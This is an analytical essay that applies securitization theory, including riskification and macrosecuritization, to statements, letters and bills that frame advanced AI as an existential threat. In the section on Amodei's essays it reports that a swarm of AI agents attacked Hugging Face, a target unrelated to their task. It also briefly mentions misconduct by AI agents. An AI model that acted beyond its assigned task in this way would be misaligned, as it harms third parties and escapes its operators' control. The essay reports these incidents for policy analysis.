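# Securitization theory and the framing of AI risk as an existential security threat

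## Securitization theory and its working parts

Securitization theory, which comes from the field of international relations, describes how political communities come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that warrants measures outside normal politics. This process is called *securitization*. *Normal politics* means deciding by the usual procedures, with open debate, trade-offs and legal constraint. Researchers at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed the theory between the late 1980s and 1998, so other scholars call them the Copenhagen School. Political scientists have since used the theory to study how governments handle migration, terrorism, epidemics and climate change.

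Artificial intelligence could now be securitized in the same way. Some researchers, company heads and officials describe advanced AI as a danger to the survival of humanity or of their own nation. Many of them also want safety reviews, meaning assessments that an AI system must pass, or that its developer has promised, before the system is trained, released or used. Securitization theory suggests that their warnings could weaken these reviews, because people who believe their survival is at stake become more willing to let governments set rules aside, including safety reviews.

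### Where the theory came from

During the Cold War, most security scholars studied military force. Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, argued in *People, States and Fear* (1983, revised 1991) that insecurity also arises in what he called the political, economic, societal and environmental sectors. In *Securitization Theory*, Baele and Thomson count the revised edition as a milestone in the debate over whether to widen the subject beyond military force.

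Ole Wæver, Buzan's Danish colleague in Copenhagen, saw merit in the sectors but thought that the wideners set no limit on what could count as a security issue. In his essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) he discussed a proposal by the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who had defined security by four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Wæver objected that this definition makes anything that can hurt anyone a potential security problem, so the word no longer distinguishes anything. He also noticed how often the wideners wrote "not only" and "more than", which suggested to him that they had applied the old idea of security to new subjects without asking what the idea contained.

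Wæver looked at what states had traditionally done in the name of security. In that tradition, a security problem is one that could end the state's existence as a sovereign unit. It comes before every other problem because a state that fails to deal with it will not be there to deal with the rest. The urgency and the claim to unusual means both follow from this priority. The threat need not be military. Wæver applied the same test to economic and political developments, and was willing to call them security problems if they could overturn the order of a state as thoroughly as a lost war.

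Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde combined the two lines of work in *Security* (1998), which treats security as a particular type of politics that can occur in any sector. In 1995 Wæver still held that the concept of security refers to the state, with few exceptions beyond societies defending their identity, and he doubted that "global security" meant anything definite. By 1998 the three accepted that a speaker might declare many more things to be in mortal danger. This change matters for claims made on behalf of humanity as a whole, for which Buzan and Wæver later coined the word macrosecuritization.

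### The parts

The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that makes the claim. In the 1995 essay this is nearly always someone who speaks for the state, and Wæver wrote that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". Baele and Thomson quote a broader list from the 1998 book, which includes lobbyists and pressure groups as well as political leaders, governments and bureaucracies.

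The *referent object* is the thing whose survival the actor says is at stake. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives examples by sector: a state's sovereignty or form of government, an economy or a single industry, a nation or a religious community, the planetary climate or one local species. The 1998 definition also requires the object to have "a legitimate claim to survival". An audience may agree that a company is about to collapse and still see no emergency, since companies in a market economy are supposed to be able to fail.

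The *threat* is whatever endangers the referent object. Later writers call it the "referent subject", which is easily confused with "referent object". The theory starts from a model of war, in which the threat is an opponent with a will of its own who wants to impose terms. Environmental damage usually has no will behind it. Wæver didn't think this made the damage less serious, but he thought it explained why extending the concept of security to the environment was a bigger step than supporters of "environmental security" supposed.

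The *audience* is whoever must accept the claim for it to succeed. *Extraordinary measures* are actions, such as going to war, assuming special powers or suspending civil rights, that break or suspend the rules that normally bind those who take them. A measure can be large and expensive without being extraordinary in this sense. For example, a legislature that debates and passes a huge defence budget in the ordinary way does not break or suspend any rules.

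Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed issues on a scale with three positions. An issue is *non-politicized* when the state does not deal with it and the public hardly debates it. It is *politicized* when it belongs to public policy and requires government decisions and money. It is *securitized* when people accept it as an existential threat that justifies going outside the usual procedures. Critical Legal Thinking illustrates the upper half of the scale with traffic accidents and terrorism. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year, yet governments manage traffic through ordinary regulation and, since September 2001, have answered terrorism with suspended rights, mass surveillance and war. An issue's position on the scale is therefore a poor guide to how many people it kills. An issue can also return from emergency treatment to normal politics, which is called *desecuritization*.

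A *securitizing move* is a claim that something threatens survival and calls for exceptional action, even if everybody ignores it. Securitization in the full sense also requires the audience to accept the claim. Confusing the two is probably the easiest mistake to make with this theory, because acceptance is harder to find than moves, which turn up in a search of speeches.

Wæver's main example of failure is the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades those governments could call a protest a threat to the order of the state and then use the police, or in the last resort Soviet tanks. Wæver argued that this stopped working because, when the final crisis came, nobody at the centre was willing to make the call to order. Public opinion alone cannot explain the timing, since the public had withheld its loyalty for a long time. He compared a securitizing move to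 raising a bet, because the speaker stakes the government's authority on one specific issue and loses some of that authority if the claim fails. For this reason, he noted, small states often avoid calling an inconvenience a security issue when they can do nothing about it, as Finland did in its dealings with the Soviet Union.

### Saying as a way of doing

The idea that a claim can change a situation comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. He pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, or who names a ship, changes the situation by speaking. Such sentences can succeed or fail, but it makes no sense to ask whether they are true.

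Wæver proposed that calling something a security threat is a speech act. A minister who calls migration a security threat seems to be reporting a fact, but she is also claiming the state's right to use whatever means it takes to stop migration. Austin had distinguished the words a person utters (the locutionary act), what the person does in uttering them, such as warning or promising (the illocutionary act), and the effect on listeners, such as fright or conviction (the perlocutionary act). Wæver classed security as an illocutionary act. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, explains that the act changes the rights and duties surrounding an issue, and that this change is distinct from any emotion the speech may stir up.

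Speaking in the right form guarantees nothing. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde therefore described three *facilitating conditions*, which make acceptance more likely:

- The form of the claim. The speaker has to follow the recognised pattern of a security argument, in which something valuable faces destruction, there is a point after which it will be too late, and exceptional action offers a way out.
- The speaker's standing. The speaker has to hold a position from which others will take such a claim seriously. A defence minister has one and an anonymous pamphleteer usually doesn't.
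- Features of the alleged threat. Listeners already fear some things, and these are easier to present as deadly. An army gathering at the border needs less explanation than the slow loss of topsoil.

Vuori reports the political scientist Holger Stritzel's complaint that Wæver blurred these conditions with what Austin called felicity conditions. Felicity conditions determine whether an act takes place at all, so a passer-by who pronounces a couple married has not married them. Facilitating conditions belong to the surrounding situation and only make the act more or less likely to succeed. The difference matters in practice because, if Wæver's conditions are facilitating, an outsider with little standing can still securitize an issue, though with more difficulty.

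### Britain and Iraq in 2003

The British government's case for invading Iraq illustrates all the parts of the theory. The securitizing actor was the Prime Minister, Tony Blair. The threat was Saddam Hussein's government and the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that Blair believed it had or was seeking. The referent object was first the safety of Britain, then that of its allies and the wider international order. As is usual in such arguments, Blair warned that delay would let the danger grow until no one could stop it. He had the authority of his office and the support of the intelligence services, and people already feared weapons of mass destruction.

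The extraordinary measure was the invasion of Iraq without a United Nations resolution that expressly authorised it, which many international lawyers regarded as a breach of the UN Charter's limits on the use of force. There were at least two audiences, and they disagreed. Drawing on a study by the political scientist Paul Roe, *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reports that Blair won the formal agreement of Parliament but not the moral support of the public.

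After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Under securitization theory, this does not affect whether the case counts as securitization, because Parliament had already accepted the claim and troops had already gone in.

### Leaving the truth of the threat open

Newcomers find this feature of the theory the hardest to accept, but two separate reasons support it. The first is that what the relevant people believed and agreed to explains why a government could do something it normally could not. A government can gain many emergency powers from an imaginary danger, but it gains none from a real one that nobody has named.

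The other reason is about responsibility. Wæver argued that calling a problem a security problem is always a political choice, even when the problem is severe, because there are usually other ways to handle it. He thought that critics who accused elites of passing off their own interests as "national security" had missed this. Such critics assume that genuine security can be defined independently of what elites declare, but in his view every attempt to define it had failed. He wanted to ask whether a given issue should be treated as a security matter at all, a question he believed both elites and their critics skipped.

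Securitization theory does not imply that threats are imaginary. Wæver treated invasions as real events that a state needs military strength to resist. Still, Critical Legal Thinking notes that mainstream security scholars accuse the Copenhagen School of not taking threats to national security seriously enough, and the complaint has some merit. The theory helps trace the effects of a claim of danger, but it does not help assess how great the danger was, which anyone judging whether a government was right to suspend a rule needs to know.

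### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics", because he thought it was a confusion to assume, as most people do, that more security is better. In his usage, security and insecurity both describe a community that faces a mortal threat, and they differ only in whether it has an answer. He preferred a third condition, in which nobody has reason to think of the matter as a threat at all.

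Wæver came to this view by watching Cold War Europe. Eastern governments could treat almost any contact with the West, or any domestic reform, as a danger to the state and use the word "security" as a pretext to crush it. People who wanted change had to press for it without provoking that response. The West German chancellor Willy Brandt followed this reasoning when he accepted the existing borders and governments in order to loosen them later, since reassured governments would have fewer excuses for repression. Wæver claims only that this policy helped create the conditions for the revolutions of 1989, not that it caused them.

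Wæver drew a second set of arguments from the environment, this time against securitizing something new. Activists liked the phrase "environmental security" because it signalled urgency, but Wæver collected warnings from several colleagues about its effects. Richard Moss expected the security label to prompt centralised responses by powerful state agencies, which suit an invasion but not most environmental problems. Daniel Deudney feared that it would feed nationalism and shift attention from damage done at home to foreign culprits. Buzan preferred to make producers, consumers and tax authorities count environmental costs in their ordinary accounts. (Later scholars described a middle course, riskification, in which governments meet a danger with lasting precaution instead of emergency action.) Underlying these worries was a more general one, that those who run the state decide what counts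 as a threat to it. Wæver saw no reliable way to stop them from using that privilege for themselves.

The idea of an authority that steps outside the rules in an emergency owes much to the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as the one who decides on the exception. Vuori recounts that Wæver adopted Schmitt's idea of security and set it against Hannah Arendt's idea of politics as something people make together and whose outcome nobody controls.

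He generally preferred desecuritization, but at the end of the 1995 essay he conceded that securitization may at times seem necessary. For example, someone worried about a return of great-power rivalry in Europe might reasonably present the break-up of European integration as a security threat in order to prevent it. Critical Legal Thinking mentions critics who go much further, arguing that the climate crisis is so grave that governments ought to securitize it, since nothing else will mobilise enough resources.

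### Disputes about what counts as a case

Researchers have applied the theory in hundreds of studies that are hard to compare. Wæver acknowledged in 2003 that the empirical work follows no standard format (quoted in Stritzel 2007). McDonald argues in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the framework itself is too narrow because it focuses on the speech of dominant actors and misses other ways of constructing security, looks at the moment of intervention and neglects the longer-term context, and defines security only through threats. Three disagreements in this literature directly affect which events an analyst will count.

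The disagreement about the audience starts from a gap in the 1998 book, which makes acceptance decisive but gives very little detail about who has to accept. The political scientist Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that the audience plays an active part. In his account, speakers adapt their claims to what listeners already believe and fear, listeners have power of their own, and the outcome depends on the circumstances in which the two meet. Mark Salter, another critic, divided the audience into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations of a convincing argument. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka suggest that analysts faced with several audiences should look for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers somebody to act.

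In the case of Iraq, Blair's securitizing move succeeded if the audience was Parliament but failed if it was the British public, even though the war went ahead. Under the concept of an enabling audience, the relevant audience is Parliament. The concept also usefully requires the analyst to identify who could have stopped the measure.

Vuori defends something closer to Wæver's original position. If circumstances explain every securitization, he argues, the speaker no longer counts as a responsible agent, and each case becomes too particular to compare with others. He wants researchers to study how the act changes rights and duties, which they can read from the act itself, separately from how it affects listeners, which requires other evidence. The two camps seem to be partly answering different questions. Vuori's approach can help a great deal in holding a speaker to account, but finding out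 whether a claim led to a policy requires Balzacq's, since a speech that no one in power believed can't explain what they did next.

Scholars also disagree over whether securitization requires actual measures or only acceptance that measures would be warranted. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote two passages from the 1998 book that appear to set different requirements. In one, the actor has to take the issue out of normal politics, which seems to require that this actually happen. In the other, the claim only has to resonate enough to make it possible to justify emergency measures. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 restatement, which Stritzel also quotes, leans towards the weaker requirement, since the shared understanding has to "enable a call for" exceptional measures.

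Analysts who require measures as evidence of securitization have something easier to observe. One study of trafficking in post-Soviet Central Asia took a change in policy as the sign that securitization had occurred. But policies change by degrees and for many reasons, so a policy change is not as clear a sign as it seems. Vuori cites a recent scheme that replaces the yes-or-no question with grades ranging from overwhelming failure, through conflicted success, to overwhelming success.

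The weaker requirement also makes the theory easier to test. If extraordinary measures were part of the definition of securitization, no evidence could count against the claim that securitization leads to them. When acceptance and measures are kept separate, a whole parliament can accept a threat as existential and then do nothing unusual about it, or a government can break its own rules for some other reason and talk about survival afterwards.

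The last disagreement concerns routine. The Paris School, a group of scholars associated mainly with the French political sociologist Didier Bigo, holds that security works largely through the daily practice of police forces, border agencies and other professionals. In *The Politics of Insecurity*, a study of migration and asylum in the European Union, Huysmans describes security policy as a continuous, gradual process shaped by what came before it. Baele and Thomson note that researchers who take this approach examine things like border fences, links between security databases and ordinary ones, and new specialist institutions. These practices can lead people to see migrants as dangerous even if no minister has ever given a speech saying they are.

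If a visa office begins to share its records with the police under an administrative agreement that nobody debates, a strict follower of the 1998 book would find no case of securitization, because there is no securitizing move, no audience, and possibly no broken rule. The Paris School would treat it as a central case. Its approach lets analysts find exceptions that officials introduce quietly and in small steps, which they would miss by searching through speeches. The drawback is that analysts can no longer say when securitization began, and may have trouble naming a security bureaucracy in which it is absent. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka want to study both the public claim and the administrative practice. That seems right as a guide to where to look, provided that analysts record which of the two each piece of evidence concerns, since a new database does not prove that anyone accepted a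 claim about survival.

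## How AI is presented as a threat to survival

The best-known claim that AI threatens human survival is a one-sentence statement from May 2023. In it, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, as Miotti (2025) notes in *Taking control*, the chief executives of the three leading AI companies.

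The CAIS statement contains most parts of a security argument. The securitizing actors are CAIS and the signatories, the threat is AI itself, and the referent object is humanity, since "extinction" can hardly refer to anything else here. But the statement proposes no specific measure, so a reader who agrees with it could want either product licensing or emergency powers. The signatories also placed AI alongside other dangers, whereas a security problem in Wæver's sense takes priority over everything else.

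Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, still class the statement as a threat-based security claim because its signatories speak of extinction, call for urgent action and compare AI to nuclear war, which governments have met with exceptional measures. This reasoning relies heavily on the comparison. Governments have also used emergency powers against pandemics, but they fight them with routine measures too, such as vaccine stocks and laboratory networks.

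CAIS's next step suggests that it had ordinary regulation in mind. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, report that CAIS helped to draft the Californian bill SB 1047. The bill would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. They find the bill's framing alarmist and cite critics who think such proposals steer American debate away from the harms AI already causes. The legislature passed the bill without suspending any rules, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

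### Grave warnings and ordinary requests

By 2026 more speakers were naming the measures they wanted. In June Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called in the magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, echoed its title in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

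| Claim | Speaker | Threat | Referent object | Measure requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | CAIS, researchers, company heads | AI that causes extinction | Humanity | None beyond "global priority" |
| Persuasion, June 2026 | Andrea Miotti | Superintelligence | Humanity, and also the nation | International prohibition |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | AI progress too fast to understand or control | Society, with no mention of its survival | US support for developing tools to pace AI |
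| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Self-improving AI and swarms of misaligned agents | Society, starting with the internet and the economy | Outside evaluators, common standards, a coordinated pace |

The July letter barely counts as a claim about survival. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than humans can control them, but they do not mention extinction. They want the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make slowing down possible, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

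The letter's wording is a poor guide to what its signatories believe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the letter but would have been more explicit about existential risk. He thought so many people were able to sign partly because the letter didn't state the full scale of the danger. In a personal comment published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Analysts could easily disagree about whether survival is at stake, depending on whether they code the letter or the comments.

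Amodei describes the danger more concretely. He is concerned that AI has begun to help build its own successors, and about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their assigned task. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He estimates the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

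Amodei's remedies are much less dramatic. Outside evaluators would get employee-level access to check whether a company follows its own safety practices. He points out that bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, though he adds that "pacing does not mean halting". Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

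The agreement between companies is the least ordinary item on this list, because Amodei expects some forms of it to be "legally challenging" and to need government support. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so he presumably has an exemption in mind. A legislature could grant one after open debate and stay within normal politics, but a president who told companies to disregard the law would be going outside it.

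In November Amodei moved further towards legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. He called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the same contrast between danger and remedy. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the essay's language about a danger unmatched "in a century, possibly ever", and then its proposal to start with transparency legislation. Amodei's advice in the essay was to "intervene as surgically as possible".

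Others besides Amodei present AI this way. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by current and former employees of AI companies, lists human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI. As the website AI for Less Suffering sets out, it then requests four commitments from companies about whistleblowing, such as an anonymous way to report concerns and an end to agreements that forbid criticism. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called recent misconduct by AI agents "a warning shot" and feared for the essential systems that keep society running, but they had responded to the danger as legislators, by passing bills.

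Some speakers still warn of the threat without proposing any measure against it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs AI development at Meta, warned that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, complained that Wang offered "no solution except a milquetoast call" to proceed thoughtfully.

The whistleblowers of 2024 described AI as a threat to survival but asked for ordinary measures. The July signatories did not mention extinction and asked only for the means to slow down later. Amodei asks for inspection and legislation. On a strict reading, none of these is a securitizing move, because none calls for exceptional action. But this reading covers only what speakers asked for, and a listener who accepts the claim about survival can use it to justify a completely different measure.

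### Calls for a ban

Miotti's essay comes much closer to the full form of a security argument. He writes that superintelligence could kill everyone, that time to act is running out, and that an international prohibition is "the only solution". He ties the deadline to whether governments could monitor a ban. They could at present, because advanced chips come from very few companies and satellites can see large data centres, but better algorithms and smaller hardware might make monitoring impossible within a few years.

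Even so, Miotti may not be asking for extraordinary measures. Governments break no rules by negotiating and ratifying a treaty. He suggests export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who try to build superintelligence, and states already use all of these. His proposal keeps the procedures and legal constraints of normal politics but leaves out its trade-offs, since he doesn't think any advantage could justify building the technology.

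His policy paper *Taking control*, written for the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, proposes more exceptional measures. An international consortium would run the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses human performance, in closed facilities with security clearances. Everyone else would have to use fewer than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train a system. Miotti put that limit at around the size of ChatGPT. Regulators would also have a "kill switch" to halt development or withdraw a system, and would practise using it in drills. Secrecy and a power to halt work immediately are closer to what the Copenhagen School meant by extraordinary measures, but whether they would qualify depends on details such as whether a law sets the conditions in advance and whether a court can review the decision.

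The same paper proposes stricter safety reviews. Companies would have to show that a potentially dangerous experiment is safe before starting it, and auditors would no longer have to prove that it is dangerous. Miotti rejects voluntary safety policies partly because they let a company set aside its promises when it thinks a competitor is creating unacceptable risks. Of these speakers, Miotti comes closest to demanding exceptional measures and is also the most opposed to waiving reviews.

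According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. These measures are drastic, but Congress would adopt them through ordinary legislation.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells instead ask whether a measure would need securitization to be adopted. They think duties to report training and test results would not, because drug makers and airlines already face similar requirements. A system in which a government or international agency registers, monitors and controls all AI above a certain capability probably would. A ban surely would too, even if every legislature involved followed its own rules. The definition of extraordinary measures is useful for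 identifying which rules somebody broke, while Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's test is useful for estimating how much fear a proposal needs to pass.

### Threats and risks

Many requests for AI safety measures fit better under riskification than under securitization. Olaf Corry (2012) introduced the concept in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, a study of climate politics. Corry was responding to writers who held that risk had become the new security. They argued that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against merely possible dangers. If so, the Copenhagen School's theory needed revision, because it barely covered such dangers. Corry instead left securitization unchanged and described riskification as a separate speech act.

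He distinguishes the two by the kind of cause they point to. Narottam Gaan, who restates the argument in an article on climate change, explains that threats concern direct causes of harm, while risks concern the conditions that make harm possible. For example, a minister who describes the use of AI to make biological weapons as a threat says that a particular group is using a model to build a pathogen and will attack. A minister who describes it as a risk says that models now give expert laboratory advice, that companies sell DNA without checking the buyer, and that these conditions make an attack more likely, whoever attempts it.

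Each grammar leads to a different policy, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells set out in a scheme adapted from a 2024 study of climate adaptation by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Treating an issue as a threat calls for defence against something external, and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Treating it as a risk calls for better governance and a more resilient society, and justifies precautions, including margins of safety, but not ignoring the law. In normal politics, the minister would instead ask how much screening is worth the burden on medical research, and might decide to do less of it.

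Precaution also has no natural end, because a government can defeat an enemy but can only keep managing the conditions that make an attack possible. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Claudia Aradau and Rens van Munster, who studied the war on terror and worried that governing through risk makes insecurity feel permanent and encourages people to police themselves. Riskification therefore grants milder powers than securitization at any one moment, but those powers may last as long or longer.

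A safety review is a typical instrument of riskification because it looks for dangerous properties before anyone is harmed and must be repeated for each new system. Amodei's evaluators fit this description well. The July letter is also an example of riskification, because its signatories blame competitive pressure and missing institutions rather than an enemy.

Corry's account of risk fits AI advocacy imperfectly because it separates risk from existential danger, while many AI advocates combine warnings of extinction with calls for precaution. For example, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings, warned in their 2024 Beijing statement of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and proposed technical research together with prudent international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the IDAIS statements as risk-based and the CAIS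 statement as threat-based, yet the danger is nearly the same in both. The main difference is that the IDAIS scientists had space to describe a remedy, while CAIS published one sentence. Analysts who sort claims by the size of the danger will find threats nearly everywhere in AI safety advocacy, while those who sort by the policy requested will mostly find risks.

### A study of American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 texts from three groups in the United States: government institutions, technical and scientific organisations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They looked for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, and included some that disagreed with the alarm. They used qualitative analysis software to label passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" or "regulation". Most codes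 came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" had only 383. The counts for "security" and "risk" are high partly because the researchers had searched for these subjects. The combinations of codes are more informative. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a much larger gap than the overall ratio of about three to one. "Militarization" coincided with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, which is close to the overall ratio. But "militarization" coincided with "adversary" 18 times, while "regulation" did so only once. The presence of an opponent therefore seems to distinguish the two grammars better than the word "threat" does.

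The clearest contrast is between President Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI and the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). The order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. The NSCAI advised the President and Congress.

| Share of all codings in the document | Executive Order, 2023 | NSCAI report, 2019 |
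|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the NSCAI report, which they take as evidence that the commission presented AI as part of a contest with a hostile rival. The code "risk" alone made up 42.24% of codings in the Executive Order. They conclude that the commission used the grammar of threat while the White House mainly used the grammar of risk, probably because the two bodies had different mandates.

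The mandates are a plausible explanation, but the documents also come from different years and presidencies. The researchers considered whether the party in power mattered, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and risk-based ones were more common under Biden. They left the question open, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the government's own use of AI reads more like risk management. Counting codes can also easily miss details that matter to the theory. For example, Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, but the order's vocabulary is mostly regulatory.

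"Militarization" accounts for 43.7% of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report, four times the share in the NSCAI report. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read this as a stronger focus on immediate threats. But the report was a briefing for legislators on AI and national security, so a neutral description of military AI would produce a high figure too. The researchers interpreted passages in context as well as counting them, but they do not report whether a second coder would have labelled the texts the same way.

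Outside government, most technical and scientific bodies spoke about humanity and called for international action. IDAIS participants often used words like "global" and "humanity", and wrote of "states" in the plural. Even some commentators who rejected talk of extinction described AI's risks as a problem for all of humanity. Exceptions include Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which presents the United States and the "free world" as threatened by China.

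The study can show that both grammars exist in American debate, but its percentages do not show how common each one is, because they come from only 25 texts that the researchers chose themselves. The texts also end in 2024, before the letters and essays of 2026. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not measure whether any text changed a policy, so their findings concern securitizing moves and leave open whether an audience accepted them.

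They recommend handling AI through risk management and, over time, ordinary politics. They do not think that invoking the nation's survival always works against this. A government that makes AI companies guard their models against Chinese theft may also keep those models from terrorists, and one that demands stricter screening of DNA orders for its own safety also protects other countries. In their view, the result depends less on whose survival a speaker invokes than on how the speaker describes the threat and which protective measures follow.

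## Humanity or the nation as the thing to be saved

The CAIS statement warned in 2023 that AI could drive humanity extinct. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that China could beat the United States to the most powerful AI. Both warnings rest on the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful, but they name different referent objects, and this affects which measures an audience will find reasonable. People who want to save humanity from AI have a reason to slow everyone down, including their own country, whereas those who want to save their country from a rival with better AI have a reason to speed up.

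### Security above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School had mostly studied what it called the middle level of world politics, where states, nations and similar groups treat each other as friends or enemies. Individuals are below this level, and the international system and humanity are above it. Buzan and Wæver (2009) explain in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* why the School expected most securitization to happen at the middle level. Groups of this size can easily present each other as threats, while a speaker who invokes individuals or the whole world has trouble finding a receptive audience.

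Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde suggested in 1998 that nations last so well as referent objects because they have rivals of their own kind. Each confrontation strengthens the members' sense of belonging together, so they accept the next claim about national survival more readily. Humanity has no such rival. It also has no parliament, army or treasury, so even people convinced that humanity is in danger don't know whom to give emergency powers to.

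Still, some claims above the level of the state have organised world politics for decades, and Buzan and Wæver introduced the word *macrosecuritization* for them. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* lists their four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the Global War on Terror. A macrosecuritization absorbs smaller security issues and ranks them beneath itself. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers treated local conflicts in Asia as part of their own struggle.

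These candidates include two different kinds of claim. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and climate change usually want to protect humanity from a technology or a physical process. Cold War leaders wanted to protect the free world or socialism, which are also larger than any state, from other people. The result was an arms race, much as in an ordinary rivalry between nations. A speaker who wants the "free world" to win the race for AI therefore has more in common with the Cold War leaders than with the CAIS signatories, even if the speaker believes that everyone would benefit.

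Vuori also points out that most states have laws that set out what a government may do in a national emergency, but hardly any law does this for a global one. When an international body declares a climate emergency, it acknowledges the danger and stresses how serious it is, but no official gains new powers.

### Sears on why states fail to protect humanity

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, tried to explain why claims on humanity's behalf so rarely lead to enough action. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a framework for security policy centred on humanity's survival, and warned that applying the national security framework to threats to that survival could make them worse. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that states which neglect humanity's survival also undermine national security, because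 the core purpose of national security is survival.

Sears tested his idea against history in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). He died in March 2023, soon after completing it, and a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract. In the dissertation, macrosecuritization means a claim made on behalf of humanity. It fails when someone with reasonable standing to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do too little to "reduce or neutralize the danger".

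This test is stricter than the Copenhagen School's, which requires only that the audience accept the claim. If every government agreed that climate change threatened humanity but emissions kept rising, the School could call that a success, while Sears would call it a failure. His test suits readers who care about the danger itself, but an analyst who applies it has to judge how large the danger was, which the original theory deliberately left open. His definition also makes it circular to argue that national securitization is dangerous because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, since "failure" already implies danger. Only the historical cases can show that national securitization causes harm.

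Sears looked at ten attempts at macrosecuritization, on subjects from nuclear winter to biodiversity loss, and studied three in depth: international control of atomic energy (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI (from 2014). Some of the ten were at least partial successes, including the efforts on the ozone layer, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons. However, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) find in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They argue that policy makers in a world of states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which presumably means treating them as permanent. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty can support either view, since it probably helped to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, but those states still have thousands of warheads.

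Sears explains the failures by the behaviour of the great powers. No world body has the authority and the means to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether these few governments agree. Their leaders hear two kinds of claim about the same danger, one on behalf of humanity and one on behalf of the nation. When they accept the national claim, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thinks that three things influence which claim they accept:

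- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much power domestic securitizing actors have over the state, and what their interests are;
- what political leaders themselves believe about the threat.

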